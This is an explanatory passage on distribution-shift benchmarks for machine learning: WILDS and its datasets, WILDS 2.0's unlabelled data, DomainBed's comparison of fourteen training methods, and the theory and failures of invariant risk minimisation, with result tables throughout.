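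Worst-group accuracy can also hide new errors. SubpopBench records other measures, including precision, the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct. Yang and colleagues found a trade-off between worst-group accuracy and the lowest precision on any class. On CelebA, a model can recognise more blond men by answering "blond" more readily, but it can then mislabel more dark-haired people as blond. Dark-haired people outnumber blond people by almost six to one, so mislabelling an extra 1% of them cancels out the gain from recognising nearly 6% more of the blond people.

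## What does WILDS test, and what did it find?

A training method that handles an artificial shift, like the one in Waterbirds, may still fail on shifts that occur in real use. Koh and colleagues cite earlier findings that models robust to corrupted images can still fail on images from another dataset, and that one method made models more robust on a standard image dataset but less robust on satellite images. They built WILDS to test models on shifts from real applications, such as a new hospital, a new camera or a later year.

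They chose ten datasets with the help of specialists in each field and set three conditions for admission:

- Models must do substantially worse because of the shift under plain training.
- The split into training and test data, and the metric, must reflect a realistic use of the model.
- The training data must give a method something to work with, which Koh and colleagues call leverage. Each dataset therefore has several training domains and records which domain each example comes from.

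Without the last condition, all the training slides might come from one hospital, and they wouldn't show which of their properties vary between hospitals.

### The formal setting

If P_d is the fixed distribution of inputs and labels in domain d, the two mixtures of domains described earlier are:

P_train = Σ over domains (q_d,train × P_d)

P_test = Σ over domains (q_d,test × P_d)

The weights q are the domains' shares of the data. With three training hospitals of equal size and one test hospital, the weights are (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0) in training and (0, 0, 0, 1) in testing. This is domain generalisation, because no domain appears in both training and testing. In subpopulation shift, every test domain also appears in training. Some WILDS datasets combine both kinds of shift.

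Because each distribution P_d is fixed, a place that changes over time has to count as a series of domains. The setting also leaves out feedback loops, in which a model's outputs change the data it later receives, as in recommendation systems.

| Dataset | Task | Domain | Type of shift | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | name the animal in a photograph | camera | domain generalisation | macro F1 |
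| Camelyon17 | detect tumour tissue | hospital | domain generalisation | average accuracy |
| RxRx1 | identify the genetic treatment that cells received | experimental batch | domain generalisation | average accuracy |
| OGB-MolPCBA | predict a molecule's biochemical test results | molecular scaffold | domain generalisation | average precision |
| GlobalWheat | locate heads of wheat in a field | place and time of the photographs | domain generalisation | accuracy averaged over domains |
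| CivilComments | detect toxic comments | demographic identity mentioned | subpopulation shift | worst-group accuracy |
| FMoW | classify land use from satellite images | year and region | both | worst-region accuracy |
| PovertyMap | estimate wealth from satellite images | country, and urban or rural area | both | lower of the urban and rural correlations |
| Amazon | predict the star rating of a review | user | both | accuracy for the user at the 10th percentile |
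| Py150 | complete Python code | code repository | both | accuracy on class and method names |

F1 combines precision with recall, the share of a class's examples that the model labels correctly. Macro F1 is the plain average of F1 across all classes, so a rare species counts as much as a common one.

### Separating the shift from a harder test

The usual way to measure a performance drop is to compare a model's score on held-out data from its training domains with its score on the test domains. The score may fall because the model transfers badly or because the test domains are harder for any model, including one trained on them.

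GlobalWheat's training photographs come from Europe, and its test photographs come from North America and Australia. A model with standard training scored 77.1% on new European photographs and 51.2% on the test photographs, a gap of 26 points. But dense planting makes wheat heads harder to tell apart, and density varies by region. Koh and colleagues therefore moved half of the test photographs into the training set, removed other photographs to keep its size constant, and tested on the remaining half. This model scored 63.3%, compared with 49.6% for the original model on the same photographs. The shift itself thus accounts for about 14 of the 26 points, and harder fields may account for the rest. In two American sessions, even the model with local training data scored only 48.9% and 34.7%, because the photographs have strong contrast and leaves hide some of the wheat.

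Ideally, the comparison model would train only on the test domains, but no WILDS dataset has enough labelled test data for that. The practical substitute is to mix some test data into the training set, which may understate the performance possible on the test domains because the model also has to fit the other domains.

Koh and colleagues used this mixed comparison where they could and other comparisons elsewhere. The table gives their main results for plain training.

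| Dataset | Source of the ID score | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | new data from the training domains | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Camelyon17 | new data from the training domains | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| RxRx1 | test domains, after mixed training | 39.8 | 29.9 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | random split of all the data | 34.4 | 27.2 |
| GlobalWheat | test domains, after mixed training | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| CivilComments | average over all comments | 92.2 | 56.0 |
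| FMoW | test domains, after mixed training | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| PovertyMap | test domains, after mixed training | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Amazon | average over all reviews | 71.9 | 53.8 |
| Py150 | new data from the training domains | 75.4 | 67.9 |

The sizes of these gaps are not comparable across rows. For iWildCam and Py150, a score on the training domains is a reasonable baseline, because the researchers randomly assigned hundreds of cameras and thousands of repositories to training and testing. The Amazon gap is harder to interpret, because even if a model had a 72% chance of being right on every review, its accuracy would be lower for some users by luck. With 50 reviews per user, its accuracy would be 64% or less for about a tenth of users. Koh and colleagues also found that accuracy for the users with the worst results was similar whether or not the model had seen those users in training, so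 testing on new users is not the main cause of that gap.

### Datasets without a drop

Koh and colleagues examined several other real shifts but left them out of WILDS because the drop in performance was small or had another cause. In one of these, a model predicted whether a pedestrian stopped by the New York police was carrying a weapon. At a threshold that found 60% of the weapons, its precision was 13.5% for Black pedestrians and 36.2% for white pedestrians. Training only on stops of Black pedestrians did not raise the precision for them, which was 13.1%. Under-representation could not explain the disparity, since over 90% of the stops were of Black or Hispanic people. The researchers suspect that the data for some groups are noisier, possibly because of biased policing.

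Other shifts lowered accuracy little or not at all. A model that identified object types in driving scenes was 87.1% accurate on a mixture of day and night pictures and 89.7% accurate on pictures without daylight. Accuracy fell by one point when the pictures came from California instead of New York. A model trained on Amazon reviews from 2000 to 2013 was at most 1.1 points less accurate on later reviews than a model trained on reviews from those later years.

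WILDS therefore cannot be used to estimate how often real shifts harm models, because it included only datasets where the shift caused a large drop in performance. The driving result also depends on the task, since earlier studies did find drops on the same pictures when models had to locate or outline the objects.

### Camelyon17: a new hospital

Camelyon17 consists of small patches from 50 slides of lymph nodes, ten from each of five hospitals in the Netherlands. The model decides whether the centre of a patch contains tumour tissue. Three hospitals supply the training data, a fourth the validation set for choosing settings, and the fifth the test set. The researchers chose the test hospital because its patches looked the most distinctive. Average accuracy was 93.2% on new patches from the training hospitals, 84.9% at the validation hospital and 70.3% at the test hospital.

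Adding one of the test hospital's ten slides to the training set raised accuracy on the other nine from 71.0% to 82.9%. The shift therefore accounts for at least 11.9 points of the drop, and the difficulty of the test patches can't explain all of it.

Half of each hospital's patches show a tumour, so the hospital alone does not help predict the label, unlike in the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues. Earlier work suggests that the drop in accuracy comes from differences in how laboratories stain the tissue, and varying the colours during training closed the gap on a related dataset made from the same slides. Colour could still act as a shortcut if the network learned to associate tumours with shades specific to the training hospitals. The drop in accuracy does not show whether this happened or whether the network has general difficulty with unfamiliar colours.

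Results also varied widely between training runs that differed only in the random seed. Across ten runs, the standard deviation of accuracy at the test hospital was 6.4 points, so the standard error would be 3.7 points for an average of three runs and 2.0 points for an average of ten. Runs with similar accuracy at the validation hospital could differ greatly at the test hospital. D'Amour and colleagues described this problem as underspecification, but Koh and colleagues did not find it throughout WILDS. Excluding Amazon and CivilComments, where the OOD score covers a smaller part of the data, the standard deviation averaged 2.6 points on OOD data and 2.0 points on ID data.

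WILDS requires ten runs for Camelyon17 submissions and three for most other datasets. In the *Get started* guide, the maintainers advise against developing a method on Camelyon17 alone. More runs do not remove the uncertainty about other hospitals, because the dataset has one fixed test hospital. The 15-point difference between the validation and test hospitals suggests that a different test hospital could have given a very different score. Most other WILDS datasets also have one fixed split. PovertyMap is the exception, with five splits that hold out different countries.

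### iWildCam: new cameras

iWildCam has about 203,000 photographs from 323 automatic wildlife cameras in several parts of the world. There are 182 classes, one of which is "empty" and covers about a third of the photographs. The model trains on 243 cameras and faces 48 new ones in the test.

Macro F1 fell from 47.0 on the training cameras to 31.0 on the test cameras, but average accuracy fell only from 75.7% to 71.6%. Much of the decline must therefore be in rarer classes, which hardly affect the average. Conservationists often care most about these classes, since endangered species are rare.

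On the 32 validation cameras, which were also new to the model, macro F1 was higher than on the test cameras, at 37.4, but accuracy was lower, at 62.7%. Cameras differ in which animals they record and in how many of their photographs are empty, and macro F1 depends on which species are in the set. The size of the drop therefore depends on which cameras are in the test, even when there are dozens of them.

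Koh and colleagues think the network probably associates particular species with particular locations, which would be a shortcut. They did not test for this, and lighting, camera angle and vegetation also change between sites. Beery and colleagues' earlier experiment with cropped photographs suggests that background is only part of the explanation.

### FMoW: later years and other regions

In FMoW, the model assigns each satellite image to one of 62 types of building or land use. It trains on images from before 2013, and the test images date from 2016 onwards. The metric is accuracy in the region where the model does worst.

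Time alone had a moderate effect, lowering average accuracy from 59.7% to 53.0%. Worst-region accuracy fell further, from 58.3% to 32.3%, and the drop within Africa was larger still. Africa was among the best regions on images from the training years, at 69.1%, but by far the worst on later images, at 32.3%. No other region lost more than 11 points. Comparing regions only on the training years, or measuring only average accuracy on the later years, would have missed Africa's drop.

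A shortage of training images cannot be the whole explanation, because Oceania also had few and remained the region with the highest accuracy. When half of the training images came from 2013 to 2018, with the total unchanged, worst-region accuracy rose to 48.6%, so the later African images are not inherently impossible to classify. Koh and colleagues consider three other explanations, none of which requires a shortcut. They suggest that buildings in Africa may have changed more over the period, and that the mix of building types there differs from the mix elsewhere. They also checked whether a satellite sensor introduced in 2014 was responsible, but accuracy declined gradually and did not drop sharply when the sensor came into use.

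### CivilComments: mentions of identity

CivilComments has the clearest link to shortcut learning. It contains about 450,000 comments on online articles, and at least ten online workers judged whether each one was toxic. Pairing each label, toxic or not, with each of eight identities a comment might mention gives 16 overlapping groups. Plain training reached 92.2% accuracy on average but only 56.0% on the worst group.

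Much of this gap arose because toxic comments are a minority and the model missed many of them, regardless of any identity they mentioned. Koh and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy to 69.2% by giving toxic and non-toxic comments equal weight in training, without using any information about identities.

The remaining differences follow a pattern. The table shows accuracy after similar training that balanced only the two labels. The share of toxic comments comes from the group sizes in the test set, which are similar to those in the training set.

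| Identity mentioned | Share of comments that are toxic | Accuracy on non-toxic comments | Accuracy on toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 32% | 72.2% | 79.6% |
| White | 28% | 73.4% | 78.8% |
| LGBTQ | 27% | 76.0% | 73.7% |
| Muslim | 23% | 80.7% | 72.1% |
| Male | 15% | 88.4% | 75.1% |
| Other religions | 15% | 87.4% | 72.0% |
| Female | 14% | 90.0% | 73.7% |
| Christian | 9% | 92.6% | 69.2% |

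The more often comments about an identity are toxic, the more often the model wrongly flags harmless ones. A model that treated the mention of an identity as evidence of toxicity would produce this pattern, but it is only a correlation across eight groups. Comments about some identities may be harder to judge, and the workers may have disagreed about them more often. Researchers could isolate the effect of the mention by replacing one identity with another in the same comment and checking whether the model's prediction changes.

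### Robust training against plain training

Koh and colleagues compared plain training with three methods that use the domain labels. CORAL penalises differences between domains in the means and covariances of the network's features. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) penalises features that would need a different final classifier in each domain. Group DRO concentrates training on the domain with the highest loss. The table gives OOD scores.

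| Dataset | Plain training | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| RxRx1 | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| GlobalWheat | 51.2 | – | – | 47.9 |
| CivilComments | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| FMoW | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| PovertyMap | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
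| Amazon | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Py150 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

Plain training scored best on eight of the ten datasets. CORAL's lead on iWildCam was small, and the methods contributed little to the gains on CivilComments. Group DRO scored 70.0% there, less than a point above balancing toxic and non-toxic comments. The versions of CORAL and IRM tested there also sampled equally from each group, and they scored slightly lower than balancing those two labels alone.

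A method can narrow the gap between ID and OOD scores without being more accurate. On Py150, CORAL had a gap of 4.7 points, compared with 7.5 for plain training, but it scored two points lower on new repositories. The gap shrank because CORAL lost even more accuracy on familiar repositories.

The comparison somewhat favours plain training, because Koh and colleagues chose the learning rate and similar settings for plain training and reused them for the other methods, tuning only the strength of the CORAL and IRM penalties. They suspect that IRM's very low score on iWildCam is partly due to a biased estimate of its penalty when domains are small. On most datasets, though, the weakest penalty they tried did best in tuning, which suggests that stronger penalties did not help.

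### Adding unlabelled data

Hospitals and satellites produce far more images than anyone can label. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2022) introduced WILDS 2.0, which adds 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the datasets. The labelled data and metrics are unchanged, so the WILDS maintainers treat earlier results as directly comparable.

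Two of the methods the researchers tested did well on some datasets. Noisy Student trains a first network on the labelled data and uses its answers as labels for the unlabelled images. A second network then learns from both sets, with random alterations to the images, and the process can repeat. SwAV first trains a network without labels to put altered versions of the same image into the same cluster, then trains it on the labelled data in the ordinary way. The table shows OOD scores for four image datasets. Its last column shows the scores for ordinary training when it also used the true labels of the extra images, where these existed.

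| Dataset | Plain training, unaltered images | Plain training, altered images | Noisy Student | SwAV | Plain training, extra images with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 70.8 | 82.0 | 86.7 | 91.4 | – |
| FMoW | 33.7 | 34.8 | 37.8 | 36.3 | 58.7 |
| iWildCam | 30.6 | 32.2 | 32.1 | 29.0 | 44.0 |
| PovertyMap | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.45 | – |

On Camelyon17, altering the training images raised accuracy by 11 points without any unlabelled data. The alterations included random colour changes, which supports the view that staining causes much of the drop. SwAV, which used unlabelled patches from the test hospital, added another nine points and reduced the standard deviation between runs from 7.4 points to 2.0. Its result therefore applies to a hospital that can supply its own slides before the model is used there, which is an easier problem than handling an entirely unknown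 hospital.

On PovertyMap, GlobalWheat, OGB-MolPCBA and Amazon, no method beat plain training, even with unlabelled data from the test domains. No method helped on iWildCam either, where the extra photographs came from cameras outside the test set. Adding the true labels for the extra images did help on iWildCam and FMoW, so those images contain useful information that the methods failed to extract.

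These results also support the original reason for building WILDS. Sagawa and colleagues checked their implementations on DomainNet, a standard benchmark in which models move from photographs to sketches. All the methods except CORAL beat plain training on DomainNet. FixMatch, which also trains on a network's own predictions, did very well on the sketches but scored 71.0% on Camelyon17, 11 points below plain training with altered images.

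### Later leaderboard results

The official WILDS leaderboard separates methods that use the supplied data and default networks from those that use other networks or extra data. Wizwand, an independent site that compiles published results, ranks both groups together, so its rankings do not isolate the effect of the training method. Its lists for three of the datasets include no results after December 2024.

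In Wizwand's *Multiclass Classification on iWildCam WILDS 2.0 (OOD)*, the top macro F1 is 46.0, from a method called FLYP with a large vision transformer. Plain training with a large vision transformer scores 41.4, about ten points more than Koh and colleagues originally obtained with a smaller network. Much of the progress on this dataset therefore came without a special method for handling distribution shifts.

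A system that uses a self-supervised vision transformer has the best accuracy, 95.4%, in Wizwand's *Medical Image Classification on Camelyon17 OOD WILDS (test)*. Plain training with alterations designed for the task reaches 92.1%. All the scores come from the same test hospital, and Koh and colleagues warn developers against fitting their methods to it through repeated use.

Scores on FMoW have improved less. Wizwand's *Satellite Image Classification on FMoW WILDS* ranks last-layer retraining first, with a worst-region accuracy of 42.8%, compared with 31.3% for plain training and 31.1% for group DRO. All three scores are below the 48.6% that plain training achieved when half of its training images came from 2013 to 2018.

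## Why did plain training win on DomainBed?

Plain training beat the other methods on most of WILDS, but Koh and colleagues had tuned it more thoroughly. DomainBed, a software testbed for domain generalisation, gives every method the same search over settings. It contains seven image datasets, each divided into domains. For each dataset, researchers train on all the domains but one and measure accuracy on the one left out. They repeat this for every domain and average the results.

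*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine methods by training 45,900 networks. The results below come from the conference version (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021), which extended the comparison to fourteen methods and 58,000 networks.

| Dataset | Domains | Images | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | three strengths of the link between a digit's colour and its label | 70,000 | 2 |
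| Rotated MNIST | six angles, from 0 to 75 degrees | 70,000 | 10 |
| PACS | art, cartoons, photographs, sketches | 9,991 | 7 |
| VLCS | four collections of photographs | 10,729 | 5 |
| Office-Home | art, clip art, product pictures, photographs | 15,588 | 65 |
| Terra Incognita | four wildlife camera sites | 24,788 | 10 |
| DomainNet | clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, photographs, sketches | 586,575 | 345 |

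For each method and hidden domain, the researchers tried 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the strength of any penalty. They repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, so the error bars include variation from the random search. On all datasets except the two made from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, every method started from the same ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

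### Choosing a model without the test domain

The search produces 20 networks, and someone has to choose one. Researchers normally use held-out data from the test distribution, but domain generalisation assumes that no such data are available. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings. They compared three rules:

- Training-domain validation picks the network with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the training domains. It assumes that the test domain resembles them.
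- Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation trains several networks with the same settings, each without one of the training domains, and tests each network on the domain it missed. The researchers then retrain on all the training domains with the settings that did best on average. This assumes that the training and test domains are draws from one larger population of domains.
- Test-domain validation, also called the oracle, picks the network with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the hidden domain.

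The oracle uses test-domain labels that would not exist in practice, so it is not a valid way to benchmark methods. A researcher with unlimited access to those labels could train on the test domain, so DomainBed limits the oracle to the final network for each combination of settings. The oracle's scores can still be too high, because the choice uses the test distribution, or too low, because the limit leaves fewer networks to choose from. The oracle is useful for diagnosis, though, because if a method does well only under this rule, good settings exist that the other two rules fail to find.

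### Results for fourteen methods

The table gives accuracy averaged over the seven datasets.

| Method | What it adds to plain training | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL | matches the means and covariances of features across domains | 67.5 | 65.0 | 69.2 |
| SagNet | randomises the style of images | 67.2 | 63.6 | 68.7 |
| Mixup | blends images and labels from different domains | 66.7 | 63.8 | 69.0 |
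| MLDG | practises adapting from one training domain to another | 66.7 | 64.0 | 68.7 |
| Plain training | – | 66.6 | 63.2 | 68.7 |
| MTL | gives the classifier a summary of the domain | 66.2 | 63.5 | 68.5 |
| DANN | makes features hard to trace to a domain | 66.1 | 63.4 | 67.7 |
| ARM | computes MTL's summary with a separate network | 66.1 | 62.2 | 68.1 |
| RSC | repeatedly discards the most active features | 66.1 | 62.7 | 68.2 |
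| C-DANN | applies DANN within each class | 65.6 | 62.2 | 68.2 |
| VREx | penalises unequal losses across domains | 65.6 | 60.6 | 68.2 |
| IRM | looks for features with the same best classifier in every domain | 65.4 | 62.0 | 66.9 |
| Group DRO | gives more weight to domains with a high loss | 64.8 | 62.7 | 67.9 |
| MMD | matches the distributions of features across domains | 63.3 | 60.7 | 66.9 |

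CORAL has the highest average under all three rules. Plain training won only in the sense that the more complex methods improved on it little or not at all. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz state that no method beat it by more than one point under any rule, but CORAL's lead under leave-one-domain-out is 1.8 points. They found no statistically significant improvement over plain training.

Some methods differed more from plain training on individual datasets than on average. On Office-Home, CORAL was 2.0 to 2.8 points ahead under every rule. MMD's low average comes mostly from DomainNet, where it scored 23.4%, compared with 40.9% for plain training, and its accuracy varied greatly between repetitions.

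Earlier studies had compared new methods with weak versions of plain training, which partly explains the result. On the four datasets with published results to compare, plain training averaged 81.9% in DomainBed, while the best published results averaged 81.6%, even with a different winning method for each dataset. Replacing a ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 raised plain training's accuracy by about five points on the five datasets not made from MNIST, far more than any rival method did. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that results on such datasets depend mainly on the pretrained network's accuracy on ImageNet.

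Network size does not fully explain plain training's win, because some of the recent methods also used ResNet-50. On PACS, RSC held the published record of 87.8%, above plain training's 85.5%. But when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran RSC under the common protocol, it scored 85.2%.

### Matching features across domains

CORAL, MMD and DANN all train a network to produce features with similar distributions in every training domain. DANN does this by training a second network to identify the domain from the features. The main network learns to classify the images while making the second network fail. If the features have the same distribution in every domain, a classifier that works in the training domains may also work in a new one.

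However, good features do not always have the same distribution across domains. In Zech and colleagues' data, pneumonia was far more common in one hospital system than in the other. A feature that reliably indicates pneumonia must therefore be more common in the first system, and forcing the two distributions to match would remove information about the disease. Arjovsky and colleagues make the same objection more generally. C-DANN allows for unequal disease rates by matching features within each class, but it can still fail if the intended feature varies between domains within a class.

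Matching the training domains also does not guarantee a match in the hidden one. To find out where these methods fail, Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, compared four errors for each trained network:

1. the error on the training domains;
2. the lowest error that a new final layer could reach on the test domains, using the network's existing features;
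3. the test error of a final layer fitted to the training and test domains together;
4. the actual test error.

A large second error means the features are poor in the new domain. If the second is small but the third is large, the features are useful there but arranged differently. If only the fourth is large, some final layer would work in every domain, but training did not find it.

On Colored MNIST, most methods failed because they matched the features of the training domains but not those of the test domain. On Camelyon17, the features became more alike across all hospitals, but those of the unseen hospitals became less useful for detecting tumours. Galstyan and colleagues conclude that matched features are neither necessary nor sufficient for generalisation. They suggest concentrating on the classifier on top of rich features, much like the last-layer retraining that worked on Waterbirds.

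### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, allows the features to vary between domains but requires their link to the label to stay the same. It looks for features on which one classifier is the best possible in every training domain:

minimise over Φ and w: Σ over domains d of R_d(w∘Φ)

subject to: in every training domain d, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower loss than w

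Here Φ turns an image into features, w turns the features into an answer, and R_d is the average loss in domain d. If the features include grass, and cows stand on grass more often in one country than in another, the best classifier for the first country relies on grass more than the best classifier for the second. No single classifier is then best in both countries.

Checking this condition exactly would require solving a separate optimisation problem for every domain at each step. The practical version, IRMv1, uses a penalty instead:

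minimise over Φ: Σ over domains d of [R_d(Φ) + λ × (slope of R_d(w × Φ) at w = 1)²]

Φ now produces the final output, and w is a single number that multiplies it. The slope is the rate at which the loss in a domain changes as w moves away from 1. If the slope is zero, slightly enlarging or shrinking all the outputs would not reduce the loss. λ sets the weight of the penalty.

### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST to test this idea. They gave digits 0 to 4 one label and digits 5 to 9 the other, then reversed the label of a random 25% of the images. They coloured each digit red or green so that colour agreed with the resulting label in 90%, 80% or 10% of the images, depending on the domain.

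| Rule | 90% domain | 80% domain | 10% domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go by shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Go by colour | 90% | 80% | 10% |

Because of the reversed labels, even a model that recognises every digit can reach only 75% accuracy, so colour predicts the label better than digit shape does in the first two domains. In the original experiment, the researchers trained on those two domains and tested on the third. Plain training scored 87.4% on the training domains and 17.1% on the test domain, while IRM scored 70.8% and 66.9%. Plain training on grey digits scored 73.0% on the test domain.

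A small calculation shows how the penalty works and why its strength matters. Suppose the labels are +1 and −1, the loss is half the squared difference between output and label, and a rule outputs either +c or −c. The slope in a domain is then c × (c − r), where r is the share of images the rule gets right minus the share it gets wrong. For shape, r is 0.5 in both training domains, so c = 0.5 makes both slopes zero. For colour, r is 0.8 in one domain and 0.6 in the other, so only c = 0 makes both slopes zero.

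The best compromise for colour is c = 0.7, which gives slopes of −0.07 and 0.07. The squares of these slopes sum to only 0.0098. The colour rule's total loss is 0.51, compared with 0.75 for shape, so λ has to exceed about 24 before the objective favours shape over this colour rule. A researcher who chose λ by accuracy in the training domains would tend to set it too low.

DomainBed's results for Colored MNIST show this problem clearly.

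| Hidden domain | Plain / IRM, training-domain validation | Plain / IRM, leave-one-domain-out | Plain / IRM, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 71.7% / 72.5% | 50.0% / 46.7% | 71.8% / 72.0% |
| 80% | 72.9% / 73.3% | 50.1% / 51.2% | 72.9% / 72.5% |
| 10% | 10.0% / 10.2% | 10.0% / 23.1% | 28.7% / 58.5% |

When the 10% domain is hidden, colour is right on 85% of the held-out training images and shape on 75%, so training-domain validation favours networks that use colour. Every method scored about 10% on that hidden domain. When either of the other domains is hidden, the link between colour and label reverses between the two training domains, and even networks trained the plain way learn shape.

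Leave-one-domain-out fails in a different way when the 90% or 80% domain is hidden. A network trained on only one of the remaining domains learns that domain's colour rule, which is right on 10–20% of the images in the other. Settings that prevent the network from learning anything score 50%, so they look better. This probably explains why plain training scored almost exactly 50%.

Model selection also helps explain why IRM did so much better in its original experiment. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li et al., 2021) lists that experiment among those that used the test domain to select models. Under DomainBed's oracle selection, which also uses the test domain, IRM reached 58.5% on the 10% domain, so good settings did exist.

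Averaging over domains hides this. Plain training's 51.5% on Colored MNIST looks like guessing, but it is the average of two scores close to the 75% limit and one of 10%. Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022), in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)*, argue for also reporting accuracy on the worst domain. Their method learns one set of features meant to work in every domain and another specific to each domain, and penalises dependence between the two sets within a class. It was competitive with other methods on average accuracy and better on the worst domain. Choosing models by this measure of dependence also worked better than standard validation.

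But poor model selection cannot fully explain plain training's success. Even with oracle selection, no method's average was more than half a point above plain training's, and IRM scored lower than plain training on all six other datasets. The search also included settings that nearly turn off a method's penalty, so that the method behaves like plain training. That could explain the many near ties, but not why some methods did worse.

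Group DRO has a more basic problem on DomainBed, where it can only give extra weight to whole domains. On Waterbirds, each group combined a label with a background, so the method could give extra weight to exceptions such as waterbirds on land. In DomainBed's Colored MNIST, colour predicts the label correctly for 80–90% of the images in any mixture of the first two domains, so no weighting of those domains makes shape the better predictor.

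### Are there enough domains?

Theory suggests that IRM may need many more domains than DomainBed provides. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analysed data with invariant features, whose link to the label is the same in every domain, and environmental features, whose link to the label varies. The analysis assumed unlimited data from each domain, so collecting more images from the same domains would not remove the problems it found.

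If the input is a linear function of these features and the network's feature extractor is also linear, IRM finds the best invariant rule when there are more training domains than environmental features. With fewer domains, or an equal number, its solution relies on environmental features. A rule that uses only environmental features can then have a lower training loss than the best invariant rule.

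Each DomainBed experiment has between two and five training domains. Two may be enough for Colored MNIST, which has one obvious environmental feature, colour. Photographs and drawings can differ in lighting, texture, background, viewpoint and much else. Nobody has counted these features, but five domains are unlikely to be enough.

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, for nonlinear functions, some rules nearly minimise the IRM objective and match the best invariant rule on almost all of the training data. In domains that differ enough from the training domains, however, these rules behave like those learned by plain training. If the link between the environmental features and the label reverses, such a rule has close to zero accuracy. The objective therefore does not exclude these rules, but the proof does not show that gradient descent will find them.

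Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, identify a problem with the practical penalty that more domains do not necessarily solve. They reduced Colored MNIST to two bits, one for shape and one for colour. With the original percentages, the practical version of IRM finds the shape rule. They then made shape agree with the label 90% of the time, and colour 80% and 75% of the time in the two training domains. In a test domain where colour agreed only 10% of the time, the losses were:

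| Rule | Test loss |
|---|---|
| Full IRM condition | 0.18 |
| Plain training | 0.28 |
| Practical version of IRM | 0.38 |

All three rules give the same answers, so their accuracy is equal, but they differ in confidence. Colour affects the confidence of the practical version more than that of plain training. This can happen because the penalty depends only on whether multiplying every output by the same number would help, so outputs can be overconfident on some images and underconfident on others as long as the errors balance in each training domain. Kamath and colleagues prove that the practical version can fail to find the invariant rule even with infinitely many training domains.

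### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Many DomainBed datasets may also be poor tests of methods designed to remove shortcuts. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz noted in their first preprint that Colored MNIST is the only dataset in which the domain changes the link between image and label. In the others, the domain changes the kind of image. Whether a test can expose a shortcut depends on how the cue's link to the label changes, so removing unstable cues helps little if they are merely absent from the test domain.

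Ye and colleagues turned this distinction into two measures. Let z be the features that do not determine the label, with distribution p in training and q in testing:

diversity shift = ½ × ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz, over values of z that occur in only one of the two

correlation shift = ½ × ∫ √(p(z) × q(z)) × Σ over labels y of |p(y | z) − q(y | z)| dz, over values of z that occur in both

Both measures run from 0 to 1. The 90% and 10% domains of Colored MNIST use the same colours, so the diversity shift in colour between them is 0. Each colour appears in half the images, and the probability of each label given a colour changes by 0.8 between the domains, so the correlation shift is 0.8. If photographs and sketches had no textures in common, the diversity shift in texture would be 1.

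Nobody knows the features z of real images in advance, so Ye and colleagues train a network to tell training examples from test examples and apply the two formulas to the features it learns. They checked the estimates on variants of Colored MNIST. When the link between colour and label was largely reversed, the estimated correlation shift was 0.67 and the diversity shift was 0. When the test digits were blue, a colour absent from training, the correlation shift was 0 and the diversity shift was 0.93. Most of the datasets they measured showed mainly one kind of shift.

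They then compared plain training with 15 other methods on four datasets with mainly diversity shift and three with mainly correlation shift. The table shows six methods on all of these datasets except Camelyon17, which is in the diversity group.

| Method | PACS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | Colored MNIST | CelebA | NICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main shift | diversity | diversity | diversity | correlation | correlation | correlation |
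| Plain training | 81.5 | 63.3 | 42.6 | 29.9 | 87.2 | 72.1 |
| RSC | 82.8 | 62.9 | 43.6 | 28.6 | 85.9 | 74.3 |
| MMD | 81.7 | 63.8 | 38.3 | 50.7 | 86.0 | 68.9 |
| IRM | 81.1 | 63.0 | 42.0 | 60.2 | 85.4 | 73.3 |
| VREx | 81.8 | 63.5 | 40.7 | 56.3 | 87.3 | 71.5 |
| Group DRO | 80.4 | 63.2 | 36.8 | 32.5 | 87.5 | 71.0 |

Ye and colleagues ranked the methods by counting the datasets on which each did better or worse than plain training by more than its standard error. RSC, MMD and SagNet ranked above plain training on diversity shift, and VREx and group DRO did so on correlation shift, but no method ranked above it on both. The ranking doesn't weight differences by size. MMD ranked above plain training on diversity shift because it gained at most half a point on each of three datasets, even though it lost 4.3 points on Terra Incognita and had a lower average.

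The lack of correlation shift in DomainBed can explain only part of its result. If it were the main reason, methods such as IRM should do well wherever correlation shift dominates. They did on Colored MNIST, where the researchers used the test domain to choose models. But on a modified version of CelebA and on NICO, a dataset of animals and vehicles in different contexts, no method beat plain training by a large margin.

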